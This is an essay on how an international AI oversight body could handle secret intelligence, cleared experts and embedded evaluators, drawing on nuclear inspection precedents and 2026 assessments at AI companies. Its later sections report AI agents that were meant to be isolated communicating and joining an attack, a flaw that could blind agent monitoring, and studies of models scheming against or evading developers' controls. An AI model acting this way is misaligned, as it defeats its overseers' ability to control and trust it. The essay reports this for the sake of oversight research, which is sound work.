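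The IAEA (2011) explained how it had assessed the documents a state had given it about Iran. It had questioned that state about its forensic checks and sources. It found the documents technically complex and interconnected, with the sort of working-level letters that a real programme produces. More than ten other states had sent consistent information, including travel and financial records, and the agency had interviewed a leading figure in the smuggling network that had supplied Iran. It judged the information "overall, credible". The IAEA then circulated Iran's written answer to the report, which let Iran reply publicly, but it did not give Iran the documents.

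Critics thought the IAEA had lowered its standards. Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009) argues that the Iranian papers lacked security markings and seals, and that the agency had been much stricter about form in the Niger case. Missing markings are a fair reason for suspicion, but smuggled working files may well include unmarked drafts. In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort on nuclear weapons before the end of 2003, which had not gone beyond studies and acquiring some technical skills. This finding supported the documents' general account but did not authenticate every page.

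The number of other states, ten or so, is less reassuring than it sounds, because intelligence services pass reports to one another. Suppose a body thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has a secret programme, and that a certain kind of report is four times as likely to appear if the programme exists. One such report raises the chance to about 31%. A second report from an independent source raises it to 64%, but if the second report only repeats the first, the chance stays at 31%. A body that doesn't know the sources can't tell which figure is right. In the Niger case, the papers were forgeries even though more than one government had supplied them.

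A tip is much more useful if it leads to something inspectors can measure, because people can then believe the result without trusting the government that gave the tip. In 2018 Israel publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. The International Atomic Energy Agency took samples there the next year and found particles of processed uranium, which Iran never explained to the agency's satisfaction.

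### A court that refused to go on

Courts have stricter rules about secret evidence. In June 2008 the International Criminal Court was about to try Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, for using child soldiers. The court's statute lets prosecutors accept documents on condition that they keep them confidential and use them only to find new evidence. More than 200 of the documents the prosecutor had collected this way, most of them from the United Nations, might have helped the defence. The suppliers would not let him disclose them, and he could not show all of them even to the judges.

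The judges halted the case because they could not tell whether a trial would be fair. They lifted the halt in November, after the suppliers agreed to let them see everything. The trial began in January 2009, and the court convicted Lubanga in 2012.

The prosecutor had accepted the material on terms that suited the search for leads, then found that they blocked a verdict. An international AI body could easily make the same mistake. The halt also put pressure on the suppliers, who relaxed their conditions within five months once they saw that the prosecution might collapse. The IAEA's Board had no rule that could halt the Iranian case in this way, so it had less leverage over its suppliers. A ruling on AI training wouldn't send anyone to prison, as a criminal trial can, but states would still find it hard to accept a ruling that they had cheated if they couldn't see why.

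### Syria, after the bombs

Governments can also withhold intelligence until after a site has been destroyed. On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert near Dair Alzour. More than seven months later, American officials told the IAEA that the building had been a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help, and showed it photographs taken inside. ElBaradei criticised Israel for bombing first and both governments for not telling the agency in time.

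By the time inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syria had cleared the site and put up a new building. The inspectors still found particles of processed uranium. Syria blamed Israeli munitions, which the agency thought unlikely, and refused further visits to the site. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. The next month the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

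Israel and the United States had reasons to keep quiet. A request for an inspection would have warned Syria, which could have stalled for months as North Korea had. American officials also said that publicity after the raid might have pushed Syria to retaliate. These arguments are serious, but any state with good intelligence and a strong air force could make them. The agency lost its chance to inspect the building before it was destroyed, and most of the world had to choose between two governments' accounts of what it had been.

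### What intelligence could add to a decision on AI training

An international AI body would need intelligence for much the same reason as the IAEA. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that confining dangerous AI research to one international laboratory would require somebody to detect unauthorised projects elsewhere. A halt in training would require the same kind of detection.

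Four kinds of claim seem likely to reach it:

| Claim | What an intelligence service might have | What the body could check | What would stay in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret training site | Satellite images, records of chip purchases, intercepted messages | Chips, cabling and electricity use, if it can visit | What the chips computed before the visit |
| Stolen model weights | Traces of a break-in, an informer | Whether two models match, if both owners give access | Copies the thief keeps offline |
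| A rival's progress | Intercepted test results, a defector | The rival's model, if the rival agrees | Unfinished work and intentions |
| A hidden safety incident | Leaked logs, messages between staff | The company's own logs, interviews | Whether the logs are complete |

The first claim is the easiest to check because a large data centre is hard to hide and can't be moved overnight. However, a data centre leaves less evidence of its activity than a plutonium plant. Blix told the Security Council that each kilogram of separated plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. A training run leaves an electricity bill and whatever records its owner chooses to keep. An operator who hears that inspectors are coming can copy the weights elsewhere, delete the logs and start innocent work on the same machines. If the body took eleven months to reach a finding, as the IAEA did with North Korea,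 the run could well be over.

To prove that its model's weights were stolen, a developer would have to let the body examine that model for comparison, which it may have been refusing to do. The suspect would have to open its model too. If the thief used the copy only inside a military laboratory, the body would probably never get the copy to compare.

Claims about a rival's progress would be the hardest to check and the most influential. A state that wants to end a halt has an interest in reporting that the other side is nearly ready. Even honest analysts may exaggerate, because intelligence services that fear missing a threat tend to overestimate it. In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite pictures showed that it had only a handful. Satellites can't correct a similar mistake about AI, because they can't show a laboratory's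 results.

Intelligence files have also become harder to authenticate. The IAEA was confident in the Iranian file partly because it was long and consistent, and a skilled team would have needed a long time to forge a thousand interlocking technical pages. Today's AI models could easily produce a plausible file of that size, with invented emails, test results and code. Training logs are plain text, with no letterhead or signature to compare. A body should therefore give little weight to a file's internal consistency and much more to details it can confirm from a separate source, such as a chip supplier or an electricity company.

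### Terms for accepting secrets

The body and the supplier should agree on terms before the body accepts a file. For each item, the supplier could say whether the body may use it only as a lead, may describe it to the accused state, or may cite it in a ruling. The body could then follow the logic of the Lubanga judges. If the accused state can't see at least a summary detailed enough to answer, the body may use the material to decide where to send inspectors but may not rely on it in a ruling. Some true accusations would fail under this rule. A less strict version would let a few vetted experts read the full file and confirm that the summary is fair, though the accused state would then have to trust the experts.

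Governments that supply intelligence should also have to say how reliable they think it is. The United States admitted its doubts about the Niger papers and lost no sources by doing so. Suppliers could say whether a report came from their own collection or from another service, without naming that service, which would help the body avoid counting one source twice.

The accused state needs a deadline as well as a right of reply, or it can stall as North Korea did. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA normally asks for an explanation before it asks for access, but it can go in first if delay would defeat the purpose. An AI agreement could copy this sensible exception, since delay would nearly always defeat the purpose of inspecting a data centre.

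UNMOVIC's single entry point for intelligence and its UN-paid staff would suit an AI body. Its one-way rule, under which governments gave intelligence but got none back, would also work with one change. Governments will want to know whether their tips were right, but answering one government privately would give it intelligence about another. The body could instead give every party the same short answer at the same time.

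Syria is the hardest case to write a rule for, since no treaty can make a government reveal everything it knows. An agreement could still require a party that wants to resume training because it believes another is cheating to first give the body its evidence and allow, say, 30 days for an inspection. A government sure of its case might ignore this rule, but it would have to do so openly. The United States and China could each block action by the Security Council, as Wasil notes Russia did when Syria broke the chemical weapons treaty. The main penalty for cheating would therefore probably be that the other side resumed training, and the rule would at least require that side to show its reasons first.

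None of this covers intelligence that a government withholds because it is reassuring. An intelligence service that discovers a rival has fallen behind or stopped a suspicious project has little reason to report it if its own government wants to resume training. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court must disclose evidence that helps the accused, but states have no such duty. Before each ruling, the body could ask every government that supplied intelligence to state in writing whether it holds any contrary evidence. A government could lie, but its officials would have to sign the answer, and the other parties could hold them accountable if the truth came out.

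## Can a few cleared experts look on behalf of everyone else?

A government that won't show a secret to a whole panel may show it to two or three people it has vetted, and everyone else relies on their word. Alliances and the IAEA have both worked this way, so an international AI body could learn from their experience. The main difficulty is that the government with the secret usually decides who may read it.

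### From the secret file to the public conclusion

An American who applies for a security clearance lists foreign contacts, travel and debts on a long questionnaire. Investigators interview people who know the applicant, and officials decide whether to trust the applicant. Only citizens can hold a full clearance. Even a cleared person needs a work reason to see a particular file, and the agency that owns the file judges whether the reason is good enough.

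Experts sign a lifelong promise of secrecy before reading anything, and breaking it can mean prison. Those cleared for the most sensitive intelligence also agree to let officials check what they later publish. They read in a guarded room without phones. They can usually take notes, but the notes are as secret as the file and stay in a safe.

The experts then have to write something that other people can read. Intelligence services often produce a second version of a report without the sources and technical details. An AI panel could similarly publish a short conclusion and put the evidence in a classified annex. The owner of the secret would have to check the public text, because the experts might not notice that a harmless-looking number reveals part of the secret. The agreement should limit that check to facts, so that the owner can't change a conclusion from "unsafe" to "needs further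 study".

The OPCW used an annex of this kind in 2018, after the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Its public summary confirmed Britain's identification of the poison without naming it. The name was in a classified report that every member state, including Russia, could read. Russia's foreign minister then announced that a Swiss laboratory had found a different chemical in the samples. The OPCW explained that it had added that chemical to a control sample to test the laboratories. The annex didn't prevent the dispute, but other governments could look up the evidence.

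### Clearances between allies, and at the UN

NATO leaves vetting to its members. Each one vets its own citizens and issues a certificate that the others accept. This works because the allies have agreed on common standards and broadly trust one another's security services. The EU's institutions also rely on national vetting.

Under a 2007 bulletin from the Secretary-General, United Nations staff mark sensitive papers "confidential" or "strictly confidential", depending on how much damage a leak would do. But no UN office vets staff to the standard of a national clearance. Depending on a government for clearances is awkward because UN staff promise not to take instructions from any government. The US government did vet Americans who worked for the UN, investigating their loyalty from 1953 during its hunt for communists, but a federal court struck down the practice in 1986.

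An AI body under the UN would therefore have to rely on national clearances or set up a vetting office that both the United States and China accepted. Using national clearances is quicker, but each one covers only the secrets of one state and its allies. The panel's American and Chinese members would read different files and then have to agree on one conclusion.

### One reader in South Africa

In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and destroyed them, and invited the IAEA to check. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) describes the three visits that followed. Kelley is an American weapons engineer who was working for the agency at the time. Most of the dozen or so people on each visit measured enriched uranium and reconstructed how much the country could have made. The rest tried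 to find out what the weapons had been and whether any were left.

IAEA employees aren't supposed to learn how to build a bomb through their work, so the agency needed someone from a nuclear-armed state who already had that state's clearance for weapon designs. Kelley was the only such employee. He conducted every interview in which design details came up, and a cleared Russian contractor helped with some of the assessment in June. Colleagues from countries without nuclear weapons inspected the sites and equipment that revealed no design information. Kelley recalls that some of them tried aggressively to get that information anyway. Under his clearance, he also couldn't tell the IAEA what he had learned about the designs, so he gave the Director General a summary that left those details out.

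The other member states had to take Kelley's word for what the weapons were. But they had a separate check on how many there had been, because his colleagues had measured the uranium and found the amount generally consistent with South Africa's account. A hidden bomb should have left some uranium unaccounted for. A cleared expert's word is much easier to trust when uncleared people can check a total that it has to match. On an AI panel, uncleared members could similarly check the computing records of a training run while cleared members study the model.

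South Africa barred inspectors from investigating foreign suppliers, because the findings might have led to prosecutions of people and companies still in the country, which had been under sanctions. It also barred them from asking about the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the weapons. Kelley thinks these limits did little harm.

The Director General also decided that member states would not receive the detailed findings. Most of the inspectors' home delegations in Vienna still encouraged them to share what they found, sometimes over dinner. Kelley sent the American ambassador a short note saying the work was going well. The US mission returned it and told him there was to be no correspondence about the visits.

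This secrecy protected the designs, but it also led the agency to lose its own records. The team leader locked them away, offices moved, people retired, and by 2004 staff could find almost nothing. Some files turned up in 2008, and a clerk destroyed them the next year. No member state had a copy. Kelley (2023) later wrote up the weapon inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya for SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, whose director described the experience as poorly preserved. An AI body could avoid losing its cleared experts' reports by keeping two sealed copies in different countries.

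### Libya's sealed documents

When Libya gave up its weapons programme in December 2003, it had a bomb design bought from Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, Libya gave copies to Britain and the United States before the IAEA's visit that month. In January 2004, IAEA inspectors from nuclear-armed states examined the originals in Tripoli and sealed them. An American aircraft then took them to the United States, where they stayed under the IAEA's seal.

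A seal shows whether anyone has opened a package, but not what is in it. In March 2004, the IAEA's Board found Libya in breach of its obligations but reported the case to the Security Council "for information purposes only" because Libya was cooperating, according to the Arms Control Association. Most of the governments on the Board had not seen the weapon design, but they could learn its most awkward feature from the press. HeraldNet reported that officials and weapons experts who knew the documents thought they pointed to China, which had helped Pakistan with its first bomb. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) named only the smuggling network as Libya's source in its section on weapons.

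The 2008 report has a useful way of telling readers how far to rely on evidence they can't see. The IAEA calls a state's account "consistent" when it fits all the information the agency has. It uses "not inconsistent", which it says reflects lower confidence, when it can't confirm the account but has found nothing credible against it. It judged Libya's account "not inconsistent" overall, partly because the programme had run in secret for two decades and left few documents. An AI panel could use similar labels for conclusions based on a classified annex.

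The agency also found that the network's weapon-design information existed in electronic form. The agency's seal in America could not stop other copies from circulating, and a seal on an AI model's weights would have the same weakness.

### Governments' own classified tests of AI models

Some governments already use cleared staff to test AI models, but for their own purposes. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear warheads, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA experts tried to make the model reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company would have struggled to run the test alone, because its staff lacked the classified knowledge to judge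 whether the model's answers about nuclear weapons were correct.

After a year of tests, the NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmful and harmless. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's team could read. Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations, so it made up hundreds of test prompts from NNSA examples and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA then checked the results. This is the closest example of secret information turned into something that uncleared people can use.

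Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, which leaves a small sample for measuring false alarms. If 100 of the prompts were harmless, for example, a classifier with a 3% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising none. In real use it did flag some harmless conversations, such as ones about news from the Middle East, which a further check identified as harmless by reviewing flagged conversations together. An outsider can work all this out without seeing classified information, but only the NNSA knows whether the list of warning signs is any good.

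The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the American institute for testing AI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, and CAISI renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Experts from other agencies also take part.

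Britain's AI Security Institute vets its staff as other government departments do. According to its job adverts, it requires a basic identity and criminal-record check, prefers candidates who can pass a counter-terrorism check, and asks for higher clearance for some posts. The institute publishes a good deal of its work, but its classified findings stay within the British government and any allies the government chooses to share them with.

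None of this requires either institute to tell an international body anything. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the American centre, now renamed, had no permanent director and had even stopped publishing its research. Former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that politics could alter or mute the findings, though others thought the move might bring the centre more influence and money.

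### A threshold nobody outside can see

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave secret testing a formal role. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting others, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether an unfinished model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it as a basis for compulsory licensing.

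Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because attackers could learn from them and developers could train their models to pass. The case for keeping the threshold score secret is weaker. RUSI contrasts the order with the EU's powers, which have a published legal basis, and objects to access that depends on criteria outsiders can't see. If a company released a powerful model without giving the government an early look, an international body couldn't tell whether the model fell below the threshold or the company had declined to take part.

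The scheme's rules are also hidden. The White House finalised them in August but had not released them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had withheld key documents from a nonprofit that sued for them, despite an earlier agreement. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders don't know whether the rules stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If they do, they could prevent an international body from testing American models. Even if they don't, the government could still block such testing with the export powers it used against Anthropic in June.

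The body may need state secrets less often than it seems. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, suggest that the assumed need for classified information may have held back work on AI and nuclear weapons. They point out that terrorists' main obstacle is getting nuclear material, so experts can study whether AI would help someone rob or sabotage a nuclear site, and they can do this without discussing bomb designs. Similarly, the evidence on whether a model deceives its developers is mostly in company files, which a security clearance doesn't entitle anyone to read.

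### Why would a rival believe them?

If an American expert with a US security clearance read classified test results and announced that an American company could safely continue training, officials in Beijing would have little reason to believe it. The expert would depend on the US government for access to future files, and perhaps for a career. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory. The commission's charges included his opposition to a rush to build the hydrogen bomb.

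The nuclear precedents avoided much of this problem. Kelley got his clearance from Washington, not from the South African government whose claims he was checking. His country also already knew how to build better bombs, so it could learn little from South Africa's designs. With AI, the state that owns the secret would usually vet the expert who sees it, and an expert from a rival state could learn methods that the rival's companies would want.

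One answer is to pair experts from rival states and require both to sign off. The United States and the Soviet Union did something close to this in 1988, when scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The experiment helped them agree on how to verify a limit on the size of nuclear tests.

Suppose two experts must both sign before a model is approved, one from the developer's country and one from a rival country. If the model is dangerous, the first would wrongly pass it 30% of the time and the second 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will pass it only 3% of the time. But if the rival expert refuses to sign for a quarter of safe models because delay helps the rival country, at least a quarter of safe models will not be approved. Pairing experts therefore reduces false reassurance but increases deadlock, a tradeoff that may be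 reasonable during a halt. Pairing helps less if both experts see only documents that the company selected, because they will probably make the same mistakes.

Reciprocal inspection gives both sides a reason to behave, since each can retaliate if the other obstructs. Brazil and Argentina, once nuclear rivals, set up a joint agency in 1991 under which Argentines inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones. Both countries enrich uranium by methods they want to protect, so each has something to lose from careless inspectors. An exchange between the United States and China would be less even, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models while the leading American companies keep theirs secret. Chinese inspectors would probably learn more than American ones, so Washington would want something else in return, perhaps access to Chinese data centres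 or military projects.

Whatever the mix of nationalities, a right to publish dissent would be useful and easy to grant. In October 2002, a classified American intelligence estimate on Iraq recorded that Energy Department experts, the government's specialists on centrifuges, doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were for that purpose. The public version mentioned only that "some" specialists disagreed, without identifying them. An AI agreement could let each cleared expert publish their name, their field and a fixed statement such as "I do not think the evidence supports this conclusion". The owner of the secret could still remove the reasons but couldn't hide the disagreement. Experts who fear for their clearances might still keep quiet, so this works best when at least one expert doesn't depend on the state under inspection.

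Countries chosen as neutral may still take sides. After the Korean War, each side chose two "neutral" countries to check that nobody brought in new weapons. Poland and Czechoslovakia, the communist side's choices, deadlocked with Sweden and Switzerland, and inspections in the South ended in 1956. Truly neutral countries may also not want to hold the secrets. In 2007 Switzerland ordered the destruction of bomb designs that its police had seized from engineers linked to Khan's network, partly because it didn't want to keep them. AI secrets would raise similar worries, and American law would still treat a Swiss expert as a foreign person. A neutral expert would be more useful chairing a pair of experts and settling narrow questions of fact on which they disagree.

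Pairs of experts with a right of dissent look like the most practical option for company secrets, but they are much harder to arrange for military secrets. The Pentagon seems very unlikely to let a Chinese officer read classified test results, whatever China offered in return.

### Who would China send?

China has no obvious single counterpart to the American and British institutes. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, presents itself abroad as China's equivalent. It is a network of universities and research institutes, so its experts could talk to foreigners fairly easily, but it has no known power to see secret models. The Cyberspace Administration has power over companies and reviews AI services before the public can use them, but it focuses heavily on political content. For nuclear questions, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs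 China's warheads, is the closest match to the American weapons laboratories. The United States has restricted exports to it since 1997.

The experts who know the most would be the hardest to send. Under China's secrecy law, staff who handle state secrets need approval to travel abroad and face restrictions for a period after they leave their posts. Foreign panel members might reasonably wonder how freely such an expert could dissent. Chinese officials could ask the same about an American who has signed a lifelong secrecy agreement with the US government.

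In the mid-1990s, American nuclear laboratories and their Chinese counterparts began to cooperate on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, and in 1998 they demonstrated the technology together in Beijing. The programme collapsed soon afterwards, as a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. It had dealt with methods for protecting material, not with warhead designs. Scientists from both countries could start cooperating on AI in the same way, by agreeing on tests using models whose weights are already public. But the nuclear programme's collapse suggests that even unclassified work may not survive an accusation of spying.

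## What do outside evaluators see when they work inside AI companies?

A security clearance doesn't give its holder access to a company's files. In 2026 independent evaluators began working inside AI companies to see those files. In principle, these embedded assessors have nearly the same access as employees. By early December two American companies had hosted them, and the most ambitious programme had already led to a public dispute over how much assessors could see.

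### Why work inside the company?

Outside evaluators used to receive a nearly finished model, often shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. An evaluator who has access only to the model can't tell whether the company's monitoring covers every agent, or how its staff respond to a warning.

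*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, proposes a standard for this access. An embedded evaluator should see what the company's own staff see when they do similar risk assessments, or what its senior alignment researchers see (the people who try to make models behave as intended). The company should grant further requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell the evaluator. This standard is useful because a company can hardly call a document irrelevant if its own safety staff rely on it.

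Working on site can also be safer for the company. Remote tests often require login credentials that work over the internet, and stolen credentials are one of the most common ways attackers get into an organisation's systems. An evaluator on site can instead use a company laptop in a locked room.

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an assessment into seven questions. The company and the evaluator have to agree on which systems and practices the evaluator may examine, and whether to do so by using the systems, interviewing staff or reading documents. They also have to agree on how long the work lasts and when it happens, such as on a date the company picks, at regular intervals, after an incident or without warning. The contract has to cover access rights, security, the evaluator's independence and legal protection. The last two questions are how much the public learns and whether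 the evaluator can alert a senior employee, the board or a government about a serious problem. None of the arrangements announced in 2026 appears to include unannounced visits, which inspectors of centrifuge plants rely on.

An evaluator inside a company will see more secrets than a remote one, some of them by accident. An employee might mention something over lunch that managers haven't heard. The remedies that Charnock and colleagues suggest come mostly from other industries:

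- **Supervision.** The company limits each evaluator's login to what the assessment needs, logs what they open, and seats them away from unrelated teams.
- **Limits on what leaves the building.** Evaluators use company devices, and the company screens their notes. A federal court in California has similar rules for patent cases, in which experts read source code on the owner's secured computers and take no copies.
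- **Vetting and cooling-off periods.** Evaluators pass a check beforehand and wait before joining a competitor. Certain senior American bank examiners can't take paid work from a bank they supervised for a year afterwards.

An evaluator bound by a strict enough waiting period may be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a competitor.

### METR's first visits

METR made the first embedded assessment in March 2026, at Anthropic. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the company's systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. One could have led the monitoring to miss much of what the agents did, and METR thought it would be very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is the best evidence so far that working inside a company helps evaluators, though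 it comes from one person's work on part of one company's systems. METR's public report contained redactions.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another American AI safety group, spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There were so many records that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They could, however, ask OpenAI how it had put the datasets together and request fuller transcripts to make up for limitations in the first set.

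METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators could establish this from transcripts, but without access to the model, they couldn't rerun it under different conditions to see when it would repeat the behaviour. An international body asked whether training may resume after an incident would need to know when the behaviour might recur more than it would need a history of the incident.

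METR also tried a method that takes much less time on site. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave its evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information on what the models could do and how staff used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public details it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. It plans to repeat this periodically, not with each model release, which would suit a body overseeing a halt, when companies might release nothing for months. However, METR relied mostly on the companies' own accounts of their monitoring, apart from what its evaluator had seen at Anthropic.

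METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The same page lists the 2025 assessments of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Qwen as having "no company involvement". METR could test those models because their weights are public, but it could not see how the companies trained or monitored them. All the embedded assessments so far have been at American companies.

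### What the companies promised and what OpenAI signed

After the attack on Hugging Face, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the priorities for outside assessors that OpenAI published ten days after Altman's promise. The company wanted assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it adequately manages the risks of a given activity. They would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. An international body would want to know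 much the same before allowing a training run. OpenAI's document also gives companies time to fix problems before publication and lets them ask for redactions.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the most ambitious project, in which a team of six would work inside OpenAI for four months. That is about 100 person-weeks, compared with three person-weeks at Anthropic in March. The team wants to find out whether training encourages models to subvert the company's controls, whether tests can provoke models into trying, whether any have tried during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. For the first stage, OpenAI promised selected public and unreleased models, training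 checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks). It can sample checkpoints from that run, read training and monitoring records, and set its own priorities within the agreed access. A ruling on a particular training run would need similar evidence. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to another METR test of its monitoring, a kind of assessment METR proposed on 14 October.

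Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse the models' internals. This looks like white-box access, which no outside evaluator was known, as of January, to have piloted on a closed model. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. If so, the programme has given its deepest technical access to the assessor that is least like an outside check.

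Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its terms in the most detail. The table compares those terms, taken from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, with what Charnock and colleagues recommend on each of their seven questions.

| Question | GovAI paper's recommendation | Transluce's agreement with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, restrictions on those agents, and model alignment | OpenAI's own alignment tests, using a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only |
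| How do they get information? | Systems, staff and documents, on a par with employees who do similar work | Models' raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety-case documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| How long does it last? | Continuously | Six weeks |
| When does it happen? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents | From early December 2026, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
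| What are the terms? | Agreed beforehand, with protection for the evaluator's independence | No payment; OpenAI reviews and approves each evaluator |
| What is published? | A detailed report at least every three months | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior safety employee, then the board, and eventually a government body | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and a board committee |

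### Is this employee-level access?

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. She added that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. Apollo's staff may talk to employees on a pre-approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

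OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said it was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

The missing messages are probably a bigger loss than the missing interviews. An interviewee knows that an outsider is listening, but old messages show what staff said to one another when they first noticed a problem. OpenAI would have good reason to refuse unrestricted access to Slack, which must contain personal matters and unrelated trade secrets. It could still open the channels where staff discuss monitoring and incidents, or let an assessor search them with a company lawyer present.

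Interviews will be less useful if staff are afraid to talk. In early October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired wrote to its oversight committees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the firings and the way the company explained them had made former colleagues afraid to work with outside experts in ways that had been normal. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. The three are not neutral about their own dismissal, but employees may become cautious even if OpenAI had good grounds for firing them.

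In early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed publicly over Apollo's access. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended to give. Chen also objected to Apollo trying to influence the decision while talks continued. According to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026), Nightingale's researchers think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

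Chen's word "initial" may mean that OpenAI plans to give more access later. But its November announcement promised several models and checkpoints for the first stage alone, which seems inconsistent with access to only part of one model's training. The scope was apparently still open to interpretation after both sides had announced the project. An agreement that named the models, checkpoints and access dates would leave much less room for dispute.

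### Who controls what the public learns?

Companies can influence a report in several ways, the mildest of which is asking the assessor to remove confidential details. OpenAI can ask this of both Apollo and Transluce. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI cannot have a finding removed simply because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Both assessors may tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI refused.

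Charnock and colleagues want stricter terms. The company would have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information, the evaluator would keep editorial control, and the report would state whether any redaction was material to its conclusions. The company would then publish a plan for acting on the recommendations and report on its progress.

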